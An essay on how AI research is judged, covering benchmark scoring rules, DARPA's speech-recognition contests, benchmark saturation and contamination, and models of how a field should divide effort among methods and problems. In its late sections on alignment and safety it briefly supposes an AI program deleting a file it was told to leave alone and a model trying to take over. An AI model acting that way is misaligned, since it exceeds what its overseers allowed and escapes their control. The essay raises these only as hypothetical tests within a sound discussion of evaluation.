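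The scoring rule could also give full credit to a mostly absurd set of guesses and none to a reasonable one. A program could make five guesses about each photograph and was counted correct if one of them matched the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, it would get full credit for guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". It would get none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, although all five might be reasonable for a photograph of a dog in the street. Roughly a fifth of the photographs had more than one plausible label. Whether allowing five guesses makes sense depends on whether the user wants a list of suggestions or a single answer.

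Aims affect some of the five kinds of conclusion more than others. The engineer and the psychologist can agree about how well a translation program will do on new sentences of the same kind, because that is a statistical question. They may disagree about whether the benchmark captures what matters about translation, because they mean different things by the task. A decision depends most directly on what people want, because its first condition is that the rule reflects their values.

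### Is it enough to state the intended use?

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers first say exactly what they want to conclude, then list the conditions for that conclusion, look for evidence on each and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Bundy similarly wanted people to say which kind of AI they were doing so that others could judge it by the right criteria. This suggests that most disputes over conflicting scores and referees' judgments would end if people stated the intended use.

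The reply works well for the two harnesses. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels, so readers can look up the one relevant to their question. The reply also works fairly well for METR, which wanted to know, among other things, whether Sol could fully automate AI research. That question was specific enough for METR to answer without a reliable time horizon. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol could not.

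A stated use has to be definite enough to test. MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two of the popular benchmarks that Baack and colleagues examined, are intended to measure progress towards "Expert AGI", the level on Morris and colleagues' proposed scale at which a system matches the top 10% of skilled adults. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and the skilled adults to compare a system with, and people who want different things from AGI will choose differently.

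Some decisions also require comparing research with different aims. Suppose a conference has room for 100 papers and receives 80 good ones on basic AI and 80 good ones on applied AI. Even if every author has stated an aim and every referee has applied the right criteria, the organisers have to reject 60 good papers, and neither set of criteria determines how many of each kind to reject. For papers that contribute to both kinds of AI, Bundy suggested assessing each contribution separately. This makes referees' reports fairer, but the organisers still have to decide how much each contribution should count.

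The reply is therefore right about many disputes over what a score or a paper shows, though nobody cited here has counted them. It helps much less with disputes over which results deserve a prize, a grant or a place in the programme, because the parties may already understand each other's aims.

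## How benchmarks allowed progress without agreement

AI researchers have made much progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) think the field moved fastest after researchers stopped trying to settle that question and began competing for scores on tasks that others had chosen.

Their history covers 1956 to 2021 and draws on 45 long interviews with researchers, managers and officials, and on archives such as the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered programs built from experts' knowledge. Many leading figures of the first decades had died, so for that period they interviewed people who had studied in those figures' departments. They also counted how many of 90,000 papers, published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, dealt with each of five approaches to AI.

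### Separate schools

After the Dartmouth workshop, the founders built schools around their own ideas of intelligence. Newell and Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted programs to solve problems as people do. McCarthy, who moved from MIT to Stanford, relied on formal logic. Minsky, who stayed at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. At Cornell, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron. They did not agree on whether a good theory should resemble the brain, resemble the mind, be simple or be mathematically exact. McCarthy later spoke of "separate empires" whose leaders mostly wanted to work alone.

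Generous funding made it easy to leave these differences unresolved. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed computing research at the American defence agency ARPA (later DARPA) in the early 1960s, believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 the agency gave MIT $2.2 million. Even in the 1980s, according to a history that DARPA commissioned, its programme managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work they paid for. Researchers informally agreed not to embarrass one another in front of the managers, who judged speakers partly by how confident they seemed and whether they were sweating.

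Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging research. In *organic evaluation*, a field judges a result gradually. Referees read it, other researchers try to use it, and over the years they build on it or forget it, weighing its accuracy, simplicity, novelty and cost. In *formal evaluation*, a central body chooses one or a few measures in advance, and everyone gets a score. A biologist's theory about bacteria usually goes through organic evaluation, while a drug based on that theory has to go through formal evaluation. Early AI had organic evaluation of a kind, but it worked badly because the schools valued different things.

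AI firms closed and grants ran out in the late 1980s. The firms had been selling expert systems, descendants of programs like MYCIN, for problems too ambitious for the technique. People had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand, and the gaps caused absurd mistakes. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had told it that men don't get such diseases. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition, recalled that "AI" became a dirty word.

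### DARPA's contests

Speech recognition had lost most of its funding earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. When DARPA returned to the subject in 1985 it had only a small budget, and a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest that would show at once what the agency was getting for its money. This way of working became known as the *common task framework*:

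1. DARPA chooses a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a rule for scoring it.
2. Teams build their programs with example data that all of them can use.
3. The programs transcribe recordings that the teams have not seen, and the rule gives each program a score.
4. The team with the best score gets the grant, and every team has to share its methods.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

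$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words the speaker said, $S$ the number the program got wrong, $D$ the number it left out and $I$ the number it added. If someone says "the ship leaves at noon" and the program writes "a ship leaves at new noon", it has got one word wrong and added one. That makes two errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 40%. Writing "sheep" for "ship" would raise the error rate no more than writing "a" for "the". Everyone involved knew that counting words was crude, because it ignored meaning and grammar.

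DARPA's Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A Carnegie Mellon team entered a rule-based program, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This statistical model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each likely to produce certain sounds, and works out the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical program beat the rule-based approach decisively.

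Some of the doubters changed their minds. Bob Moore, who was trained in formal grammars, recalled in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he first heard the speech researcher Fred Jelinek explain a statistical approach in 1984, he was sure it could not be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, at DARPA's meetings among other places, and he gradually came to accept the approach, as did much of his field. The conversations may have persuaded him as much as the scores did. Liberman's obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, credits Jelinek with helping to make competitive evaluation the standard way of doing research in many fields, so the practice did not come only from a funder.

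DARPA had practical reasons for insisting on benchmarks. Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, said the research was meant to provide technology that the Department of Defense needed. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think that no other sort of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America. DARPA in effect supplied a complete research problem, with a target, limits and a success criterion, and researchers who took part could keep whatever aims they liked.

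### A narrower question

Laudan and Laudan's theory of dominance showed how people with different standards can agree if one option is best by all of them. A benchmark can produce agreement even when no option meets that condition, because it leaves out the standards people dispute. Someone who thinks intelligence is logic and someone who thinks it is a property of neural tissue can both see that one program transcribed 80% of the words correctly and another 70%. Both can then borrow the better program's methods without conceding anything about intelligence, because the benchmark measures only transcription accuracy.

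A benchmark can be solved while the scientific question behind it remains unanswered. Structural biologists hold a contest every other year in which programs predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well that Koch and Peterson regard the task as effectively solved. They add that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds into its shape. Drug designers can use the predicted shapes, but biophysicists who study folding get only accurate predictions of its end result.

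In *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary in the journal Digital Society, Campolo (2025) sees benchmarking mainly as a way to reduce conflict, which he considers to have been the normal condition of AI. In his view, benchmarks do this by setting theoretical disputes aside and giving researchers small, steady improvements to work on. He compares this with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which in the historian Theodore Porter's account adopted cost-benefit analysis because of political pressure rather than any natural liking for it. Speech recognition researchers also resented being graded at first, but Liberman remembered that they soon began to test their programs as often as they could, a habit he compared to gambling.

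Campolo observes that benchmarking works best when researchers accept that a single benchmark is relevant, and that they can't use scores to explain why they chose that benchmark in the first place. Researchers who disagree about the problem can therefore still disagree about which benchmark to use. In the 1980s DARPA settled the choice of task by funding it, so researchers did not have to agree on that either.

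### From many methods to one

Even with shared scores, several families of methods competed for about 25 years, and each was fashionable for a time. Decision trees, whose reasoning is easy to follow, were popular around 1990. In the mid-1990s many researchers turned to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes and come with mathematical guarantees. Neural networks competed throughout.

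Accuracy mattered most in these years, but researchers also judged methods by other criteria. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers that also evaluated methods on theoretical and psychological grounds. Researchers often drew learning curves, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has seen, so a method that learned from little data got some credit. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, a good method had to be accurate without using too much data or computing time.

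The deep network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. In Koch and Peterson's counts, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

If the number of papers on an approach stays flat while the field grows, the approach's share of the field shrinks. If 200 papers a year deal with support vector machines while the total grows from 2,000 to 10,000, their share falls from 10% to 2%, even though nobody has stopped working on them. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this in a footnote, but elsewhere they write that deep learning grew at the expense of the other approaches and that these effectively faded away. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) goes further and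 says they faded rapidly. The counts are just as consistent with most of the older researchers carrying on while newcomers chose deep learning. The other approaches mostly lost attention, but the counts do support the claim that the field became a *monoculture*, in the sense that one approach and one standard of success crowded out the rest.

Researchers still disagreed about what counts as success. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for work they had done ten years earlier. In their speech, they compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why the networks worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied that sticking to methods backed by theory and ignoring ones that work better is like looking for lost keys under the street light despite knowing they were dropped elsewhere. They disagreed about whether a method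 that performs well but is hard to explain is good enough, and neither side questioned the scores.

### Benchmarks, computers or data?

Koch and Peterson's causal claim is stronger in some versions than in others. The University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a summary of Koch's research, calls the move from peer review to benchmarking "pivotal" in the field's narrowing to deep learning. The abstract of a later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that they became hard to judge by anything else.

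Another explanation for the progress is that computers got faster and data more plentiful. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, and Koch and Peterson themselves say the models did badly for so long because computers were too weak and digital recordings too scarce. Progress in neural networks had to wait for graphics chips, which Andrew Ng and his students showed could greatly speed up training, and for datasets like ImageNet.

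*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Around 2000, support vector machines looked better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and researchers moved to them. Neural translation programs existed by 1997, but statistical ones without neural networks stayed ahead for many years. The methods that did best in such comparisons thus changed over time, depending on the available machines and data.

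The timing also suggests that benchmarks alone didn't cause one approach to take over. Researchers had been competing for scores for 25 years before that happened, and it happened just when the chips and the data arrived. A contest run by sociologists suggests that scores alone don't guarantee progress either. In 2017 they invited teams to predict how the lives of children in a long-running study of families would turn out, and machine learning did poorly because the data were too limited.

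Computers and data can't fully explain the switch to large networks either. Faster chips made these networks more accurate, but not easier to understand or able to learn from a handful of examples. A field that cared about those things as much as accuracy would have had less reason to switch. Benchmarks gave accuracy so much weight that better accuracy was reason enough.

Money is a third possible cause. Most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to a history by the National Academies, so DARPA could have pushed researchers towards speech recognition whether or not it scored them. To separate these causes, one would want to compare AI with a similar field that had the same computers, data and money but no shared scores, and Koch and Peterson do not have one. Their counts also start in 1993, six years after the first contest, so they can't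 show what changed when the contests began. The safest reading is that benchmarks let researchers who disagreed learn from one another's results, and later helped one approach take over once the hardware suited it. Nobody knows how much progress the field would have made without them.

### Rankings that replicate

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks but calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts the standard criticisms, for example that researchers tune their programs to the test and that benchmarks serve the interests of large companies. He traces benchmarks back to the late 1950s, long before DARPA's contests, and thinks they followed no scientific principle. Statisticians advised keeping the test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and used it repeatedly.

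He thinks they succeeded because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another even when the scores do not, as happened with ImageNet. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, ranks models in much the same order as ImageNet. For the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

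This is good evidence that the contests identified better methods, not just lucky ones, and that thousands of researchers weren't merely learning the quirks of one set of photographs. It doesn't help someone who wants something other than accuracy, because researchers use all of these datasets to rank models by how often they classify a picture correctly. If Rahimi and Recht wanted methods they could understand, accuracy would be the wrong standard for them even if the ranking replicated on a hundred datasets.

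Hardt also doubts that this stability has survived the arrival of language models. A model that has read much of the internet may have practised for a test more than its rivals have, so the better-prepared model can beat the better one. He thinks developers could correct for this by giving every model the same practice material before the test. A harder difficulty is that language models do many things, so benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. In that case a weak newcomer can change the order at the top. Suppose models A and B take five tests, and the overall winner is the one with the best average rank:

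| Model | Rank on tests 1–3 | Rank on tests 4–5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, against A only | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

A ranks ahead of B until C enters. C is clearly the worst of the three, but it comes between B and A on the last two tests, which puts B first even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this, but somebody has to decide how much each test should count. GLUE, a well-known benchmark of nine language tasks, counts them all equally, which Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. A researcher who cares mostly about one of the nine has no reason to accept the average.

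### Does the arrangement still hold?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Benchmarks have started to saturate very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the set came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

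The two figures come from different problem sets. The first had 50 problems, and the second, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, had 43. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but these errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of them without getting credit, its score would have been about 47%.

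SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, failed in a different way. It was among the 15 benchmarks that developers highlighted most in 2025, in the collection Baack and colleagues examined. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability properly, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems made up about a sixth of the set, so a lead of a few points near the top might have meant very little.

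Both episodes can be read as signs of health, since Epoch corrected its own problems and OpenAI gave up a test on which it had been advertising results. Campolo describes the usual response to saturation as making a harder test, after which the competition continues much as before. But ImageNet was useful for nearly a decade, while Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Each replacement requires researchers to decide again what to test, and the more often they have to decide, the less a benchmark helps them set aside their different aims.

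It has also become less clear who chooses the tasks. In the 1980s a single agency could choose the task for a whole field. Even later, a few institutions had much of the influence. Koch told AIhub that about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. Today's developers each advertise their own selection of tests and build more of them themselves. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the people who created the benchmarks that developers highlighted worked in industry, rising to 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025.

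Some evaluators have gone back to asking people. On the Chatbot Arena website, users type in whatever they like, see answers from two models and choose the better one. A formula from chess then ranks the models based on these choices. Koch and Peterson point out that this resembles organic evaluation, because users can weigh anything they care about. But nobody knows what users are weighing or whether they are competent to judge. Researchers with different aims can therefore agree on which model users preferred without knowing what made its answers seem better.

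Alignment may be the hardest test for this arrangement. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the field used to ask whether machines can behave intelligently, and now asks whether they can do so while being aligned, interpretable and safe. They think the answers to the old question did not depend on who was judging, whereas people have to work out what "aligned" means through discussion. This overstates how objective the old question was, since nobody agreed on what intelligent behaviour was either. DARPA avoided that disagreement by measuring how many words a program transcribed correctly, which anyone with a recording could check.

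Researchers could try the same with alignment by agreeing to count, for example, how often a model obeys harmful requests. They would first have to agree on which requests are harmful, and a low count would still be only weak evidence that the model would not try to take over. Speech researchers took a smaller risk by ignoring meaning, because users could see at once when a transcript made no sense.

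## Whether the field should pursue one problem or several

A field that relies entirely on one method is in trouble if that method fails. This is one reason to worry about what Koch and Peterson call deep learning's monoculture, and some who share this worry want the field to pursue more problems as well as more methods. But researchers could try many methods on a single problem, so an argument for more methods is not automatically an argument for more problems.

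### Ten researchers, one problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how scientists should divide themselves among rival methods. He imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can rule out structures with X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. In the story, only the models would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure. Each of them chose sensibly, but the group would have had a better chance if some had built models.

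An invented example shows how much a better bet might be worth. Ten researchers want a program that translates a language with few written texts. They can train a neural network on related languages or build a program around the language's grammar. With $n$ people working on it, each approach has the following chance of success:

$$p_1(n) = \frac{0.9\,n}{n+5} \;\text{ (network)}, \qquad p_2(n) = \frac{0.6\,n}{n+5} \;\text{ (grammar)}.$$

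Every extra person adds less than the one before. The first researcher on the network adds 15 percentage points and the tenth adds about two. With all ten on the network, the chance of success is 60%. If seven work on the network and three on the grammar, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.525)(1 - 0.225) \approx 0.63.$$

No other split does better, though the gain is only about three percentage points. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can work. This simplifies the algebra and makes splitting up more valuable, because the second method then succeeds only where the first fails.

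In one version of his model, a method with potential $p_i$ succeeds with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, where $k$ measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. A community of $N$ scientists should put some of them on the less promising method whenever

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} < kN.$$

If the better method has twice the potential and there are ten scientists, $k$ only has to be above roughly 0.07, meaning that the first person to take up a method achieves about 7% of its potential. One of Kitcher's real cases is continental drift. Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, reached a similar conclusion with a different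 model, in which mavericks spur conventional researchers to produce more.

Kitcher also thought that ambition could lead researchers to divide their efforts much as public spirit would. If the ten researchers compete for a prize that everyone in the successful group is equally likely to get, each has a 6% chance while all ten work on the network. The first to switch to the grammar would have a 10% chance, so someone will switch. Each move makes the next one less attractive, and with seven on the network and three on the grammar, everyone has a 7.5% chance and nobody gains by moving. This ignores the possibility that both groups succeed. If they would then toss a coin for the prize, people stop moving at 8 to 2, which is nearly as good.

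Ambition helps less when an approach needs many people before it produces anything. For example, there might be two approaches, only one of which can work. With five or more people, the established approach has a 50% chance of success and the new one has 40%, but one person working alone on the new approach has only a 4% chance. If all ten researchers follow the established approach, each has a 5% chance of the prize, so nobody will switch alone. If five switched together, each of them would have an 8% chance, and the community's chance of success would rise from 50% to 90%. Kitcher's remedy was to rely on heads of laboratories, who can change direction and take their graduate students with them.

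### When the approaches serve different problems

Now suppose that the people working on grammar want to find out why learners make the mistakes they do, and that their success would not produce a translation program. Somebody has to decide how much each problem matters. With a weight $w$ on translation and $1-w$ on learners, the value of a split is

$$V(n) = w\,p_1(n) + (1-w)\,p_2(10-n).$$

| Weight on translation | Best split (translation to learners) |
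|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 to 6 |

An engineer who sets $w$ at 0.8 and a psychologist who sets it at 0.3 can agree on every probability and still want quite different departments. Kitcher's model justifies using several methods on one problem, but it can't be used to choose between problems, because $w$ is one of its inputs.

Kitcher partly saw this. In his general model, scientists may have different goals, and a community is doing badly only if another distribution would give every scientist a better chance of getting what they want. By that standard, putting all ten people on translation is a mistake, since both the engineer and the psychologist would gain if one person moved. But between splits of 9 to 1 and 4 to 6, every move helps one of them at the other's expense. Kitcher then assumed that everyone has the same goal and wrote that dropping this assumption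 only makes the problem more complicated. That understates the difficulty, because without a shared goal there may be no best split. He left open how to divide people between fields, and between science and everything else society wants.

The example contains one argument for pursuing both problems. A split of 6 to 4 gives the engineer about 92% of the value of her favourite split and the psychologist about 96% of hers. Both lose little by compromising because the last few people on either problem add so little. If each problem needed eight people to make any progress, the same split would solve neither.

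### Disagreement that should end

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave another reason to keep pursuing rival methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with doctors who have an old drug with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each doctor prescribes the drug she currently thinks better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If early results happen to be poor, the whole group can abandon the new drug even when it is better, and nobody then learns any more about it.

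Zollman found that groups in which every doctor heard every result agreed sooner than groups in which each doctor heard from only two others, but were more often wrong. The better-informed groups lost their differences of opinion too early. His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach. The study had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

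The benefit of less communication in Zollman's model depends largely on how hard the problem is. Zollman set the two drugs' success rates at 50% and 50.1%. In a thousand patients, the better drug cures one more on average, while chance alone typically shifts the number by about 16. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with six doctors who each treated a thousand patients a round. When the new drug's success rate was 51%, the less connected group's advantage was only about two percentage points, and at 53% and above it had practically disappeared. On these easier problems, poor communication only slowed everyone down. Rosenstock and colleagues consider limiting communication bad general advice, since a community seldom knows how hard its problem is.

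They do think the value of temporary diversity holds up across models. Doctors who are slow to change their minds can preserve this diversity without anyone hiding results, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a similar case for teams. But diversity has to be temporary to help. In Zollman's model, researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree on the better option.

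The doctors in Zollman's model all want the treatment that works more often, so they should eventually agree. The engineer and the psychologist don't share a goal that would lead them to agree. If half the field studies learners and half builds translation services, their differences may last forever without anyone having made a mistake. Zollman's result supports patience with people who still prefer symbolic methods for building capable machines, but it doesn't show that the field should also study the mind.

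### Ideas that need time

Lotfi and colleagues make an argument that applies to problems as well as methods. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one use and later became important for another. For instance, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone preserves them while they look unpromising. A field that judges everything by benchmark scores may lose ideas before anyone discovers what they are good for.

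One example is the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It drew little interest for about a decade and later powered voice assistants. Another is attention, a technique for letting a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. It came from work on machine translation, and AlphaFold 2 later used it to predict the shapes of proteins, which led to a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Nobody could have planned for that work to draw on research from a community that included linguists.

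These cases show that neglected ideas can matter, but they include only ideas that survived, and nobody has counted the neglected ideas that deserved their neglect. Some of the cases suggest that the system is less hostile than Lotfi and colleagues fear. In 2014 a paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it.

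Lotfi and colleagues concede that lost inventions can't be observed, and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison is partly fair, but conservationists also have to choose what to spend money on. The direct evidence of narrowing is a study that found the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the cost of computing and the industry's priorities could also have contributed.

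Reuse gives a researcher a selfish reason to support work on someone else's problem, but the reason may be weak. In the example of the ten researchers, an engineer who cares only about translation would not give up even one person unless she thought that a success with learners had a better than even chance of leading to a translation program too. A large field can take more such gambles, because its thousandth translation researcher adds much less than its tenth.

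### Does intelligence have a standard that safety lacks?

Lotfi and colleagues think exploration matters even more for safety than for intelligence. They believe people have to work out together what counts as safe, while intelligence can be measured against standards that don't depend on who is judging, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or whether a player has won under the fixed rules of Go.

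But researchers chose such tasks to get around the question of what intelligence is, as Lotfi and colleagues themselves point out. Someone who doubts that recognising birds takes intelligence can still accept every label in the dataset. Safety also has tasks with definite answers. People can check whether a program deleted a file it had been told to leave alone, or whether a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. So for both intelligence and safety, people have to choose the task, but they can settle much of the rest by observation.

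Their position is stronger when reasonable standards conflict, and they give fairness as an example. Suppose a lending program assesses two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in group A would repay a loan but only 20 in group B would. In both groups, the program approves 80% of those who would repay, and 80% of those it approves do repay. This means it approves 10 of the 50 people in group A who would default (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). The program treats the groups equally by the first two measures but not by the third. As long as the repayment rates differ, no program that makes mistakes can equalise all three, and more data won't show which inequality is worst.

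Researchers who study intelligence have such conflicts too. For example, Chollet wants a system that learns quickly, while OpenAI wants one that works well. Measuring safety seems to differ from measuring intelligence in degree, mostly because researchers have less experience with it. They have had decades to find out how well scores for speech recognition or translation predict useful programs, but much less time to find out whether a model that refuses harmful requests in a test is safe in other respects. This is a good reason not to settle on one safety score yet, but a weaker reason to think that measuring safety is a wholly different kind of task.

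### One architecture for every problem

A field can work on many problems and still depend on one tool. Researchers first designed *transformers*, a type of neural network, for translation. By 2022 transformers also led the rankings in image classification and speech recognition, and many people in machine learning welcomed this unification of the field. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) asked in *Should attention be all we need?* whether the usual reasons for valuing unity in science apply to it.

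Most arguments for unifying a science apply badly to AI. Physicists can describe very different things with a few laws because everything is made of the same particles. AI would have a comparable basis if transformers worked like brains, but engineers have repeatedly preferred what performs well to what resembles biology. For example, a real nerve cell transforms its inputs before adding them up, but few people have copied this in artificial networks, even though it would often take changing only one line of code. A unified theory can also help explain separate findings, as the kinetic theory of gases did for several gas laws. But nobody can yet explain in comparable detail why transformers work, and a transformer that handles both text and images may contain separate mechanisms for each.

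Fishman and Hancox-Li grant that shared tools are useful. People who work on images can now read papers on language and borrow techniques from them, even if the two groups don't agree on what the work is for. A common architecture may therefore make it easier for a field to pursue several problems.

Concentrating on transformers makes alternatives harder to develop, because each year of work on transformers produces more software and experience for the next. Anyone who wants to switch is in much the same position as Kitcher's lone researcher, who can't get a new approach started. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that older convolutional networks became competitive with transformers on large image collections once researchers added some of the recent engineering improvements. Part of the transformers' lead had therefore come from the attention they received. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that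 only a similar investment in other neglected methods could show whether they would do as well.

They also worry about the sciences that use AI. Researchers trust a result more when different methods lead to it, and they lose that check if every method is a version of the same one. Engineers with a general-purpose model may also be tempted to leave out people who know the subject, such as linguists. The psychologist who wants to understand learners would suffer most, because the engineers could meet their own standard without her.

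### The case for convergence

Variety also has drawbacks, as the separate schools of early AI showed. Shared data, code and contests make results comparable, which Lotfi and colleagues call a real and valuable benefit. Results also accumulate more easily when the next team can start from the last team's program. If ten groups each collect their own recordings to test speech recognition, they repeat much of the same work and still can't tell whose program is best.

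In Kitcher's model, everyone should work on the better method when even the whole workforce is too small to exhaust it. AI has many researchers, but training a large model also takes money and computers, and there may not be enough of these for several approaches at once. A funder could reasonably decide that one well-equipped project is worth more than five that are too small to work.

Engineers and psychologists can use the same software and data even if they have different goals. Agreeing on a single score is riskier, because it saves effort only for researchers who want what the score measures, and others may have to work on improving it to get published.

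### Tracks, lotteries and stated aims

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a community can't rely only on an invisible hand to distribute its efforts well, and that institutions inside and outside science matter too. Lotfi and colleagues suggest several changes to AI's institutions. A conference could rank papers twice, once for novelty and once for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list, so that a promising idea with poor scores could still get in. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already does something similar by judging papers on correctness and significance instead of novelty or benchmark gains. Separate lists should help when referees have been mixing up the criteria, but somebody still has to choose the weight $w$ by deciding how many places each list gets.

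Conferences could also draw lots among papers that referees rate about equally, as some research funders do with applications. Referees' scores are noisy, and a lottery keeps a shared prejudice from deciding every close case. A lottery does little for unpopular problems, though. If 900 of 1,000 borderline papers are about deep learning, about 90% of the winners will be too.

Lotfi and colleagues want riskier work to have protected venues and long-term funding, with a time limit and a later review of the results. They admit that nobody can tell in advance which neglected ideas deserve protection. The review will need its own criterion for success, and a psychologist's project could fail simply because an engineer wrote that criterion.

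They would also treat strong disagreement among referees as a possible sign that a paper is breaking new ground. Such disagreement can also arise because a referee has misread the paper. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) warn in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, a study of how developers build AI systems, that not all disagreement is useful, and they recommend that people share their reasons along with their judgements. An editor who reads the reasons can at least see whether two referees disagree about the evidence or about what the paper should have tried to do.

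Another remedy is for authors to state their goals, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes a detailed version in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*. Authors would state an idea, say where it should and shouldn't hold, and predict an observable pattern in a model's behaviour that follows from it. Reviewers would judge these separately from benchmark scores. One of his examples is mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two examples, such as 70% of a cat picture and 30% of a dog picture. If the idea is right, the network's answer should shift smoothly from "cat" to "dog" as the share of dog in the blend increases. A small experiment can test this, even if the network doesn't set a benchmark record.

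The proposal would reduce the computing needed to test an idea, which would help researchers without large computers. But it favors one aim over others. Diaz-Rodriguez considers ideas about how learning systems work to be the field's central object, so an engineer who builds a much better translation program without knowing why it works would have less to offer. His three worked examples are well-known papers that succeeded under the existing rules, so they show that this style of research can be fruitful, but not that new instructions to reviewers would produce more of it.

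Nobody cited here has tested any of these remedies in AI by comparing conferences or funders that adopted them with similar ones that did not. A conference could start by randomly assigning some borderline papers to a track that ignores benchmark scores. Ten years later, it could check which papers other researchers had built on. The organisers would have to decide beforehand whose use of a paper counts, because a paper that changed how psychologists study learners might have had no effect on any translation program.
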